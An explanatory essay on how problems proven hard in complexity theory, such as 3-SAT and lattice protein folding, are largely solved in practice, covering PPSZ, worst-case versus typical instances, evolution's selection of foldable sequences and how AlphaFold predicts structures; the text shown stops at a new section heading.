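# Problems proven hard in theory but largely solved in practice, and what they say about the limits of a capable planner

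## What a proof of hardness says and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Its best-known results are proofs that certain problems are hard, including folding a simplified protein, playing chess perfectly on boards of any size, satisfying a long list of logical conditions, and finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For each of these, either no efficient general method exists or one exists only if a famous conjecture is false. Yet computers now predict the structures of real proteins, beat every human at chess, and routinely solve large commercial logic and routing problems. People draw opposite conclusions from this about the limits of advanced AI. Ramez Naam has argued that self-improving machines would soon stall because most interesting problems get harder much faster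 than they get bigger. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) argues that discovering proofs will stay inherently difficult for any computer. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to Naam that his argument ignores the conditions under which the theorems apply.

### Classes of problems, with one small formula

Take three variables x, y and z, each of them true or false, and this formula:

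(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, which is true when at least one of its three entries is true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding, for any formula of this shape, whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For this formula the answer is yes, with x true and y and z false. The formula is one *instance* of 3-SAT, and hardness theorems are about the infinite collection of all such formulas.

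P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because one can plug in the proposed values and check each clause. The definition covers only "yes" answers, and nobody knows whether "no" answers to 3-SAT always have short evidence too. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) illustrates the asymmetry with routes. A tour within a given distance budget proves that one exists, but if the budget is one unit below the best tour anyone has found, failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

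A *reduction* turns instances of one problem into instances of another without changing the answer. For example, the formula above can be turned into a graph with one dot for each of its twelve entries. Lines join the three dots within each clause, and also join every entry to each of its negations, such as every x to every ¬x. The new problem is to pick four dots with no two of them joined. Any such pick takes exactly one entry from each clause and never takes both a variable and its negation, so setting the picked entries to true makes the formula true. The dots x, ¬y, x and ¬z, one from each clause in order, give the solution above. A fast program for picking unjoined dots would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

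A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently, that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and the same is true of 3-SAT. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hardness proof implies intractability only if P differs from NP, that is, if no such method exists. Nearly all specialists believe that P differs from NP, but the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review.

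PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Games are a natural source of examples. Suppose Ann sets x, then Bob sets y, then Ann sets z, and Ann wants the formula to be true. The four clauses all hold exactly when an odd number of the variables are true, so Ann can always win because she moves last. Deciding who wins this kind of game on an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. This is also not an unconditional proof of hardness, because nobody has shown that P differs from PSPACE.

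EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, where the exponent may be any polynomial in the input's length. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if it lies in that class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. The proof that these problems are hard needs no unproven conjecture. It rests on a result from the 1960s, when Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that enough extra time makes strictly more problems solvable. Suppose a polynomial-time program A could decide, for any program M whose text has length n, whether M accepts its own text within 2ⁿ steps. Let D be a program that runs A on its input and gives the opposite answer. D also runs in polynomial time, so with enough blank padding in its text, it finishes within 2ⁿ steps when run on itself. Then D accepts its own text exactly when A answers that it does not, so A cannot exist. Since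 A's task lies in EXPTIME, a polynomial-time method for any EXPTIME-complete problem would also solve that task, so no such method exists.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one of these containments is strict, but nobody has proved which.

### Two exponentials at 100 variables

"No polynomial-time method" covers a wide range of running times. The crude way to decide whether a 3-SAT formula with n variables is satisfiable is to try all 2ⁿ assignments. Faster methods, still exponential, have existed for decades, and the best known kind descends from an algorithm called PPSZ, after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) describes PPSZ as going through the variables in random order. If some small set of the remaining clauses already implies a variable's value, the algorithm sets the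 variable to that value; otherwise it flips a coin. If the run fails, it starts again.

Each variable that the clauses force saves a coin flip, and so halves the expected number of runs. When a formula has exactly one solution, the classical analysis shows that each variable is forced with a probability that approaches 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.61. Of 100 variables, then, the algorithm has to guess about 39, and a run succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^38.6. Jiang and Cai's bound for general 3-SAT is 1.307031578ⁿ. For 100 variables that comes to about 4 × 10¹¹ runs, against 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments for the crude method. At a billion trials a second:

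| Variables | Trying every assignment, 2ⁿ | PPSZ, about 1.307ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | under a millisecond |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 7 minutes |
| 200 | about 5 × 10⁴³ years | 5.7 million years |

The times for PPSZ are somewhat too low, because the bound counts runs and leaves out the polynomial amount of work in each run. No plausible correction would close a gap of eighteen orders of magnitude. Both columns grow exponentially, and although PPSZ is still feasible at 100 variables, neither method is at 200.

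The base of the exponential has also fallen. According to Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011), the general bound for 3-SAT was 1.3633ⁿ in 1998, and his modification of PPSZ lowered it to about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, that reduces the bound by a factor of nearly seventy, even though 3-SAT is still NP-complete.

Until recently most researchers thought that the running time had to stay of the form cⁿ for some c above 1, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it, with a running time of 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI supplied a version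 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams would examine the argument. The post's author had not verified the argument but considered the hypothesis finished. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the refutation as settled, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still calls it a claim.

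The new algorithms make no practical difference to anyone with a formula to solve. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that the bound Anthropic proved for its method overtakes the older algorithms only at about 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. His improvements lower that to about 2 to the power 8.6 billion, a number with some 2.6 billion digits, and he finds that OpenAI's method has even larger crossover points. His paper is a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, but another researcher's separate calculation agrees with his figures for Anthropic's companion bound, which is stated in clauses instead of variables. The new algorithms also leave P versus NP open. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new running time is consistent with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules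 out any running time of the form 2 to the power L^(1−ε), where L is the formula's length and ε is any positive constant.

### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

If a problem is NP-hard, then unless P equals NP, no deterministic algorithm can solve every instance of every size exactly in polynomial time. A planner or an engineer rarely needs an algorithm that meets all of these conditions at once.

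A hardness theorem about growth puts no bound on any fixed size, because any finite set of instances has a fast method, if only a giant table of answers. Even the EXPTIME-completeness of chess on n-by-n boards sets no bound for the ordinary 8-by-8 game. The label "NP-hard" also doesn't determine how fast the running time grows. Brunner and colleagues track how much a reduction inflates the input. If it turns a formula of size s into an instance of size about s, nearly the full exponential hardness carries over. The standard reduction to finding a round trip through a planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) produces an instance of size about s², so it rules out only running times below roughly 2^√n. Ignoring constants, 2^√n is 1,024 at n = 100.

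A proof of hardness also leaves open how hard particular instances are. A reduction proves hardness using the instances it produces, which can look quite unlike those that arise in practice. The dots and lines above, for example, form a rather odd network because they were built to encode a formula. An instance may also have structure that makes it easy. The example formula is true exactly when an odd number of its variables are true. A formula made up entirely of such blocks, over any number of variables, can be solved by the elimination method that schoolchildren learn for simultaneous equations. A general 3-SAT solver that doesn't detect the pattern may still take a very long time.

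What about typical instances? Theorists distinguish the *worst case*, the cost on the most difficult instance of each size, from the *average case*, the cost on instances drawn from a stated distribution. The two can lie far apart even for easy problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of two sorting methods: Quicksort has a worse worst case than merge sort and usually runs faster anyway. (Smoothed analysis, which measures the cost after small random changes to the worst inputs, is one attempt to explain such gaps.)

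Hardness also limits *heuristics*, methods that often work well but carry no guarantee. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects results on these limits. If a polynomial-time heuristic for any NP-hard problem gave wrong answers on only polynomially many inputs of each length, P would equal NP, so such a heuristic is as unlikely as an exact polynomial-time method. Even a heuristic that made somewhat more errors would have consequences that almost nobody believes.

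The sense is very strict, though. There are 2ⁿ binary inputs of length n, and a heuristic that failed on 2^√n of them would contradict none of these results. At n = 1,000, that is about three billion failures among some 10³⁰¹ inputs. Counting errors doesn't show which inputs people care about, so a user might never meet a failure or might meet little else. Hemaspaandra and Williams also show that padding the inputs with useless symbols is enough to shrink the error rate for some NP-complete problems, which suggests that the count is a fragile measure of difficulty.

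Randomised methods such as PPSZ depart further from the theorem's terms. Any solution PPSZ finds is correct, but if many runs find none, the formula is only very probably unsatisfiable, which is good enough for most purposes. Randomness has lowered the base of the exponential, but it probably cannot remove the exponential. Hemaspaandra and Williams review evidence that any problem a randomised method can solve in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, also has a deterministic polynomial-time method. If so, a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also make P equal to NP.

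### Approximation can be hard too

The remaining option is to accept an answer that is close to the best. An *approximation guarantee* is a proof that a method's answer always lies within a stated factor of the optimum. Some NP-hard problems have excellent guarantees. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora found a polynomial-time method that finds a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest when the cities are points on a plane.

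Max-3-SAT, which asks for an assignment that makes as many clauses true as possible, is much harder to approximate. If the four missing sign patterns are added to the example formula, it contains all eight possible clauses on x, y and z, and every assignment makes exactly seven of them true. A clause on three different variables is false under only one of the eight settings of those variables, so random assignments make 7/8 of such clauses true on average, and a simple procedure can always find an assignment that does at least as well. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction if P differs from NP. He showed that, for any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to tell formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which no assignment makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of them true. A polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee better than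 7/8 would tell them apart for small enough ε.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not make approximation easy either. Assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues show that even algorithms that run for 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps on m clauses cannot distinguish fully satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a fixed share of clauses false. They do not claim Håstad's 7/8 for this gap.

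Håstad's bound is a worst-case bound. It limits what a polynomial-time method can guarantee across all formulas, so a solver that makes every clause of one formula true does not contradict it.

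## Why natural proteins fold although lattice folding is NP-hard

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. In water the chain folds into a compact shape, its native state, on which the protein's function depends. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that some small proteins, once unfolded, refold by themselves into their native shapes when normal conditions return. The sequence of amino acids was evidently enough to fix the shape. Anfinsen proposed that the native state is the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the energy of the chain and the water around it, corrected for the effects of temperature. Folding then looks like an optimisation problem over all the shapes the chain can take. Even very simplified versions of this problem are NP-hard, yet many proteins fold within seconds.

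### Levinthal's estimate

In the late 1960s, before the hardness theorems were proved, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated how long a protein would need to try every shape. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives a standard version of the calculation. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 links. If each link can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years, compared with the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years. Measured folding times run from microseconds for small proteins to hours for some large ones, according to *Life in Phases*, a review of protein solutions.

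Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random and must follow specific pathways. Zwanzig and colleagues showed that a weaker assumption is enough. In their model each link is either correct, as in the native state, or incorrect, and it switches back and forth at random, independently of the other links. An incorrect position costs an energy penalty U. The natural unit for such a penalty is kT, the typical energy of the random jostling that a molecule undergoes at temperature T. If each link has ν incorrect positions and one correct one, the rate of going wrong divided by the rate of going right is K = ν·e^(−U/kT). The average time until all N links are correct at once is then approximately

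(1 + K)ᴺ / (N·k₀)

where k₀ is the rate at which a correct link goes wrong. With three positions per link, ν is 2. Without a penalty K is also 2, so the numerator is 3ᴺ, which is Levinthal's number. Zwanzig and colleagues guessed that a wrong link corrects itself about 10⁹ times a second. For 100 links their formula then gives:

| Penalty for a wrong link | Average time to fold |
|---|---|
| none | about 8 × 10²⁸ years |
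| 1 kT | about 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | about 1 second |
| 3 kT | 1 to 2 microseconds |

A penalty of 2 kT is small and physically reasonable, and it shortens the time by a factor of more than 10³⁶. The time still grows exponentially with chain length. The gain comes from a smaller base, 1.27 instead of 3, as it does with PPSZ for satisfiability. For 300 links, the formula gives about six trillion years at 2 kT and 80 seconds at 3 kT.

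Zwanzig and colleagues did not expect their model to be directly useful as a theory of folding, and it leaves out most of the physics. It also assumes that each link has its lowest energy in the correct position, whatever the positions of the other links. A chain with that property is easy to fold, but the model does not explain why a real protein should come close to having it.

### Funnels and frustration

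Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, picture the energy of each possible shape as height on a landscape. If all the wrong shapes have the same energy, the landscape is a flat golf course with a single hole, and a ball rolling at random takes a very long time to drop in. If the energy falls as the chain gets closer to its native state, the ground slopes towards the hole from every side, like a funnel. Dill and Chan compare the unfolded chains to skiers who start at different points on a mountainside and reach the same valley by different routes. On this view, no chain needs a specific pathway, and Levinthal's paradox came from assuming that the landscape is flat.

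Real landscapes also have bumps. Part of a chain may fold in a way that lowers the chain's energy but blocks the native shape, and the chain must then gain energy to undo that fold before it can go on. Dill and Chan credit Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes with first exploring this bumpiness, in models they adapted from spin-glass physics.

Spin glasses are materials with magnetic atoms scattered through them. Some pairs of atoms have their lowest energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways. Suppose each pair among three atoms has its lowest energy when the two point in opposite ways. In the simplest models, atoms can point in only two directions, so at least one pair has to point the same way. Physicists call such a conflict *frustration*, and it fills the energy landscape with valleys that are not the lowest one.

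Finding the lowest-energy state of a general spin glass is NP-hard, and real spin glasses don't reach theirs. Denef and Douglas (2006), in *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, describe what happens when experimenters magnetise a sample, cool it and remove the external field. The magnetisation drops quickly at first, then ever more slowly, and the sample never fully settles in any time that an experimenter can wait. Spin glasses are a useful comparison for proteins because they show that a material with a badly frustrated energy landscape gets stuck before it reaches its lowest-energy state.

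### Folding on a grid

To prove theorems about folding, theorists needed something simpler than a real protein. The HP model, which the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed in 1985, represents a protein as a chain of only two kinds of unit, H for hydrophobic (water-avoiding) and P for polar. The chain lies on a grid, with at most one unit on each point and consecutive units on adjacent points. A *contact* is a pair of H units that are adjacent on the grid but not consecutive in the chain. The best fold has the most contacts, which mimics how water-avoiding parts of real proteins gather in the core.

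The smallest interesting chain is HPPH, the worked example in Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?*. On a square grid it has five possible shapes, not counting rotations and mirror images. With the first H at (0,0), the two Ps at (1,0) and (1,1), and the last H at (0,1), the chain forms a U. The two Hs are side by side, which gives the U one contact. The straight line, the two L shapes and the zigzag have none, so the U is the native state.

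Nobody has an efficient general method for folding long chains on a lattice. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a chain has a fold with at least a given number of contacts on a cubic grid. *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, 1998) proves the same for the square grid. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Protein Folding in Lattice Models* (Istrail and Lam, 2009) collects similar theorems for several other models.

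The square-grid proof starts from the Hamilton path problem, which is to decide whether a network of dots and lines has a route along the lines that visits every dot exactly once. Crescenzi and colleagues give each of the n dots a code word of 8n binary digits. The words for two dots differ in 3.5n places if a line joins the dots and in 4n places otherwise. The researchers write each code word, as Hs and Ps, into the middle of a long string, make many copies of every string, and prove that in the best fold the strings must lie side by side, so that their middles form a nearly solid square of Hs. Copies of the same string match perfectly. Contacts are lost only where strings for different dots lie next to each other, and more are lost if no line joins the dots. The total loss stays within a set limit exactly when neighbouring groups of copies always belong to joined dots, and the order of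 the groups is then a Hamilton path. A final step, which takes some extra work on the network, joins all the strings into one chain.

This construction produces enormous chains. For a network of n dots, Crescenzi and colleagues use 180n¹⁴ strings, and the length of each string grows as the fourth power of that number. A network of ten dots becomes a set of strings with about 4 × 10⁸¹ units, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The length is still polynomial in n, so the proof holds, and a reduction with shorter chains may well exist. But this proof doesn't show that folding is hard for chains of a few hundred units.

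Fast algorithms can find folds guaranteed to have a fixed fraction of the most contacts possible. On a square grid, each step along the chain changes the colour of the square, as on a chessboard, so two units can touch only if they are an odd number of places apart in the chain. *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) bases its algorithm on this rule. X is the number of Hs in odd positions or the number in even positions, whichever is smaller. Each contact joins an odd H to an even one, and each H has two free sides (three at the ends of the chain), so no fold can have many more than 2X contacts. The algorithm bends the chain at a point where one arm holds about half of the odd Hs and the other about half of the even ones, loops everything else out of the way, and lays the arms against each other. That gives about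 X/2 contacts, a quarter of the maximum. On the cubic grid, a similar construction reaches three-eighths.

A shape with three-eighths of the best possible number of contacts may look nothing like the native state, so the guarantee is of little direct use to a biologist. Heuristics do much better on the chains tried so far. Davis (2016) ran a randomised search on standard test chains for the square grid in a master's thesis, *A Parallel Trajectory Swapping Wang-Landau Study Of The HP Protein Model*. The search matched the best known number of contacts for chains of 50, 60 and 64 units (21, 36 and 42), and fell one contact short on each of three longer chains, one of 85 units and two of 100.

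### The sequences that evolution kept

Crescenzi and colleagues present their theorem as a more compelling form of Levinthal's paradox, because even the simplest abstraction of folding is NP-complete. Istrail and Lam call it a fallacy to infer from this that nature solves NP-hard problems quickly. The HP model simplifies the physics, but it also generalises the problem, because it treats every string of Hs and Ps as a protein. The theorem covers all of those strings, and cells make only a few of them. Istrail and Lam add that a more realistic model can be easier, since extra detail brings extra constraints. For example, the best approximation guarantees at the time of their survey were better for HP chains with side branches than for plain ones.

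Bahi, Bienia and colleagues (2013), in *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?*, instead question the set of shapes used in the hardness proof, which allows any shape in which the chain does not overlap itself. They start with a straight chain, rotate parts of it by quarter turns, and forbid overlaps along the way as well as at the end. These moves can't reach some of the shapes the proof allows. The objection is weaker than it looks, because real chains can also move in other ways, and a smaller set of shapes doesn't make the search easy.

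The restriction on sequences matters more. In *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model*, Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues counted the strings that have exactly one best fold on the square grid, as a stand-in for proteins with one stable shape. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 units, 24,925 (about 2.4%) qualify. For other strings, the number of equally good folds grows exponentially with length. Aichholzer and colleagues point out that the known proofs of NP-hardness fail if the best fold must be unique. So even in the HP model, those proofs leave open whether protein-like strings are hard to fold.

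Natural proteins are among the easy cases because evolution selects for sequences that fold reliably, since an organism whose proteins misfold is less likely to leave descendants. The string theorists Denef and Douglas used proteins as an analogy when they asked how the universe could have settled into a state that is NP-hard to find. Complexity theory deals with worst cases, they write, whereas there is "strong evolutionary pressure to select for best case instances". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson made the same point in 2005, in a survey of physical processes proposed as fast solvers for NP-complete problems. In the language of spin glasses, natural proteins are minimally frustrated. According to *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, selection has left sequences in which few of the interactions conflict in the native state, and many different sequences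 meet this condition for the same shape. Selection also helps programs that predict natural structures, such as AlphaFold, because most of the sequences they handle are products of it.

Natural selection had to find such sequences, and Denef and Douglas concede that this search may itself be computationally hard. They answer that evolution had billions of years and a huge number of trials. It also didn't need the best possible sequence, only one that folded well enough.

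Random sequences can test this explanation. Denef and Douglas report that artificial random chains generally fail to settle into a unique shape, and Aichholzer and colleagues cite similar experience with synthetic polymers. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, for any that would bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They estimated that roughly one in 10¹¹ was functional. Binding a particular molecule is a stricter test than folding, so the share of random sequences that fold must be higher, but the experiment suggests that evolution could ignore most possible sequences.

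Denef and Douglas go on to say that NP-hardness would lead one to expect random chains to fail to fold, but a worst-case theorem implies nothing about random sequences. A chain can also fail to fold because it has many equally good shapes, which is a different defect from having one best shape that is hard to reach. The experiments support the claim that evolution selected for foldability, but they are not evidence that NP-hardness explains why random chains fail.

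Even selected sequences sometimes misfold. Istrail and Lam quote the biologist Jonathan King on chains that misfold and clump together, and on the links between folding defects and Alzheimer's, Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. Prions, which cause mad cow disease, have the same sequence as a normal protein but a different, very stable shape, and they can convert normal copies to that shape. So a protein's native state need not be its lowest-energy state, and a cell can manage with a shape that the chain reaches quickly and keeps for long enough. Cells also make chaperones, proteins that keep unfolded chains from clumping and give some stuck ones another chance to fold. Many chaperones use up ATP in the process.

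## What AlphaFold solved and what it did not

Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 experimenters had done it for around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences, so biologists badly wanted a program that could predict the structure from the sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) described AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind and the first to regularly come within about an atom's width of the experimental structure. Two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

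### Blind tests

The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes mainly from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or will soon solve, but have not published. Research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers pick proteins that are difficult for the programs, so CASP targets are on average harder than newly solved structures chosen at random.

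For single chains, the main score is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the prediction over the real structure, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Another common measure is the root-mean-square deviation, a typical distance in ångströms between predicted and true positions.

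At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method, measured over the best-fitting 95% of each structure. Its summed score, which CASP uses for ranking, was 244.0, and the second-placed group's was 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative among the training structures.

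Four years later, at CASP16, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models, most of them from AlphaFold or programs built around it. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds (a domain is a part of a chain that folds as a unit) "nearly solved", because the field as a whole got every target's overall fold right. Truncated sequences, irregular stretches and chains that change shape when they bind another chain still caused trouble. Complexes of several chains were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize, and each group got only about a quarter of those targets right.

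The CASP organisers' summary (CASP, 2026) describes big jumps in accuracy in 2020 for single protein chains and in 2022 for complexes, followed by what looks like a plateau in 2024. Predictions of how proteins bind small molecules such as drugs (ligands) were often less accurate than experiments. For RNA and DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly when no related structure was known.

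The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first on single chains, immune complexes and complexes overall. The team's program runs several prediction engines and chooses among their candidate structures. The rankings don't measure how closely the winning predictions matched experiment, so CASP16 remains the better guide to accuracy.

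### From related sequences to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for proteins related to the target protein. One of these databases covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up the related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain.

The alignment contains information about the protein's shape because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even when they are far apart in the sequence. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80. A mutation that reverses the charge at 12 weakens the fold unless a second mutation reverses the charge at 80. Across thousands of related proteins, the two columns of the alignment will then tend to vary together. *Starting at Go* describes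 how researchers turned to such statistics around 2010, when it had become clear that methods based on physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy.

Earlier programs calculated the correlations with an explicit formula, used them to predict which positions touch, and passed the result to separate software that built a structure. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Structure Prediction*, point out that mistakes at one stage carried over uncorrected to the next. AlphaFold 2 uses one neural network to go from the alignment to the coordinates, and training adjusts the whole network at once. Jumper and colleagues gave it no formula for co-variation. During training they hid some entries of the alignment and required the network to fill them in, which rewards it for learning how positions depend on each other.

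The first part of the network, called the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks. It works on two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. Each pair's entry comes to hold an estimate of how the two positions lie relative to each other. The blocks rely largely on *attention*, an operation that updates each entry with a weighted mixture of other entries, using weights that the network computes from the entries. Each block passes information from the alignment table to the pair table and back.

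If positions i and j are 5 ångströms apart, and j and k are 6 apart, then i and k can be at most 11 apart. A table of pairwise estimates can easily violate this rule, and then no three-dimensional shape fits the estimates. Some of the network's updates to the pair table therefore revise each pair using the other two sides of triangles that contain it. These updates don't enforce the rule, but they make it easy for the network to learn consistent estimates.

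The next part, the structure module, treats every amino acid as a separate rigid body. They all start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly shifts and turns each one. Links between neighbours may break along the way, so every part of the protein can adjust at once without dragging the rest of the chain with it. The program then feeds its results back through the whole network several times, a step called *recycling*. Jumper and colleagues read out the provisional structure after each of the 192 blocks that a protein passes through over these repeated passes. For one bacterial protein, the network reached the right structure within a few blocks, while a small coronavirus protein, ORF8, needed nearly all of them.

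The network estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid on a scale from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. On 10,795 recent protein chains, the estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy.

The network learned to predict structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally solved structures, using a scoring rule that penalised the distances between predicted and true atom positions. The trained network then predicted structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and the researchers trained a new network from scratch on the most confident of these predictions mixed with the real structures. Each training run took about eleven days on 128 specialised processor cores. Once trained, the network could predict the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids in roughly a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search.

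### AlphaFold 3 and the models of 2025 and 2026

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. It still builds a table of pairs, but it replaces the structure module with a *diffusion* module, a network trained to remove noise added to real structures. To make a prediction, this module starts from random atom positions and refines them in steps, so a user can run it many times to get different candidates.

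Several groups have since built models with the same basic design. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) compared four of them on one set of complexes. Each model produced 25 candidates for each case, and the researchers scored the one with the model's highest confidence rating. "Acceptable" and "high" are thresholds of 0.23 and 0.80 on DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted contact surface matches the real one.

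| Model | Protein–protein, acceptable / high | Antibody–target, acceptable / high | Protein–ligand, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 74% / 45% | 52% / 25% | 61% |
| Protenix | 74% / 44% | 48% / 23% | 63% |
| ESMFold2 | 76% / 45% | 52% / 24% | 64% |
| OpenDDE | 74% / 42% | 59% / 29% | 55% |

The four models perform similarly, and none is best everywhere, but they fail on partly different cases. When Jang and colleagues combined the models' pair tables, the best combination got 68% of the antibody cases acceptably right, up from 59% for the best single model. So some improvement is still possible without new data, although the share of highly accurate antibody predictions rose only from 29% to 32%.

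This accuracy is already enough for wide use. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including DeepMind and the chip company NVIDIA has added almost two million predicted complexes, selected for high model confidence, to a public database.

### How the task differs from the NP-hard one

In the HP model, a rule gives the energy of every shape, and the task is to find the lowest-energy shape for any sequence of units. AlphaFold 2 runs a fixed series of calculations that outputs a structure, rather than searching for the lowest-energy shape.

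The first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018, was closer to the textbook picture. Mullane (2020), in *Protein folding in the modern era*, explains that its network predicted, for each pair of amino acids, how likely their distance was to fall in each of 64 ranges, and made similar predictions for the angles along the chain. The program turned these predictions into an energy-like function for that one protein and moved downhill on it until it could go no lower. But the network had already used the alignment to build a landscape on which moving downhill usually led to a useful structure, whereas the hardness theorem is about landscapes that nobody has smoothed in advance.

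Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2's training goal as predicting the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Two details in their paper make it clear that the program does not aim at the chain's own lowest-energy shape. Some proteins fold only in the presence of haem, the iron-containing group that gives blood its colour, and AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shapes without any information that haem is there. An exact energy calculation on the bare chain should leave such a protein unfolded. The program also has an optional last step that uses a conventional model of the physical forces, which repairs distorted bonds but does not make the overall structure more accurate.

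The running time of AlphaFold's network grows roughly as the 2.5th power of the protein's length, which is polynomial. The network takes 1.1 minutes for 384 amino acids and 2.1 hours for 2,500, so a 6.5-fold increase in length makes it take about 115 times as long. Unless P equals NP, no network of this kind could find the best fold of every HP chain, however much training it had. Biologists don't need one that can, since the sequences they submit are mostly ones that natural selection has kept because they fold.

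Recent tests of general-purpose AI models give some idea of how much the databases contribute. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that these models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, but that predicting a complete structure remained a clear weakness. The Japanese-language report on HeadTopics gives average TM-scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are usually above 0.5 for two structures with the same fold. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and an unreleased model scored 0.38, while the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93. In Zheng, Chen and colleagues' *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026), coding agents did reasonably well with sequence and structure databases and much worse without them. General models are improving at this task, but the best results still depend on the record of evolved sequences and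 solved structures.

### Whether the model learned any physics

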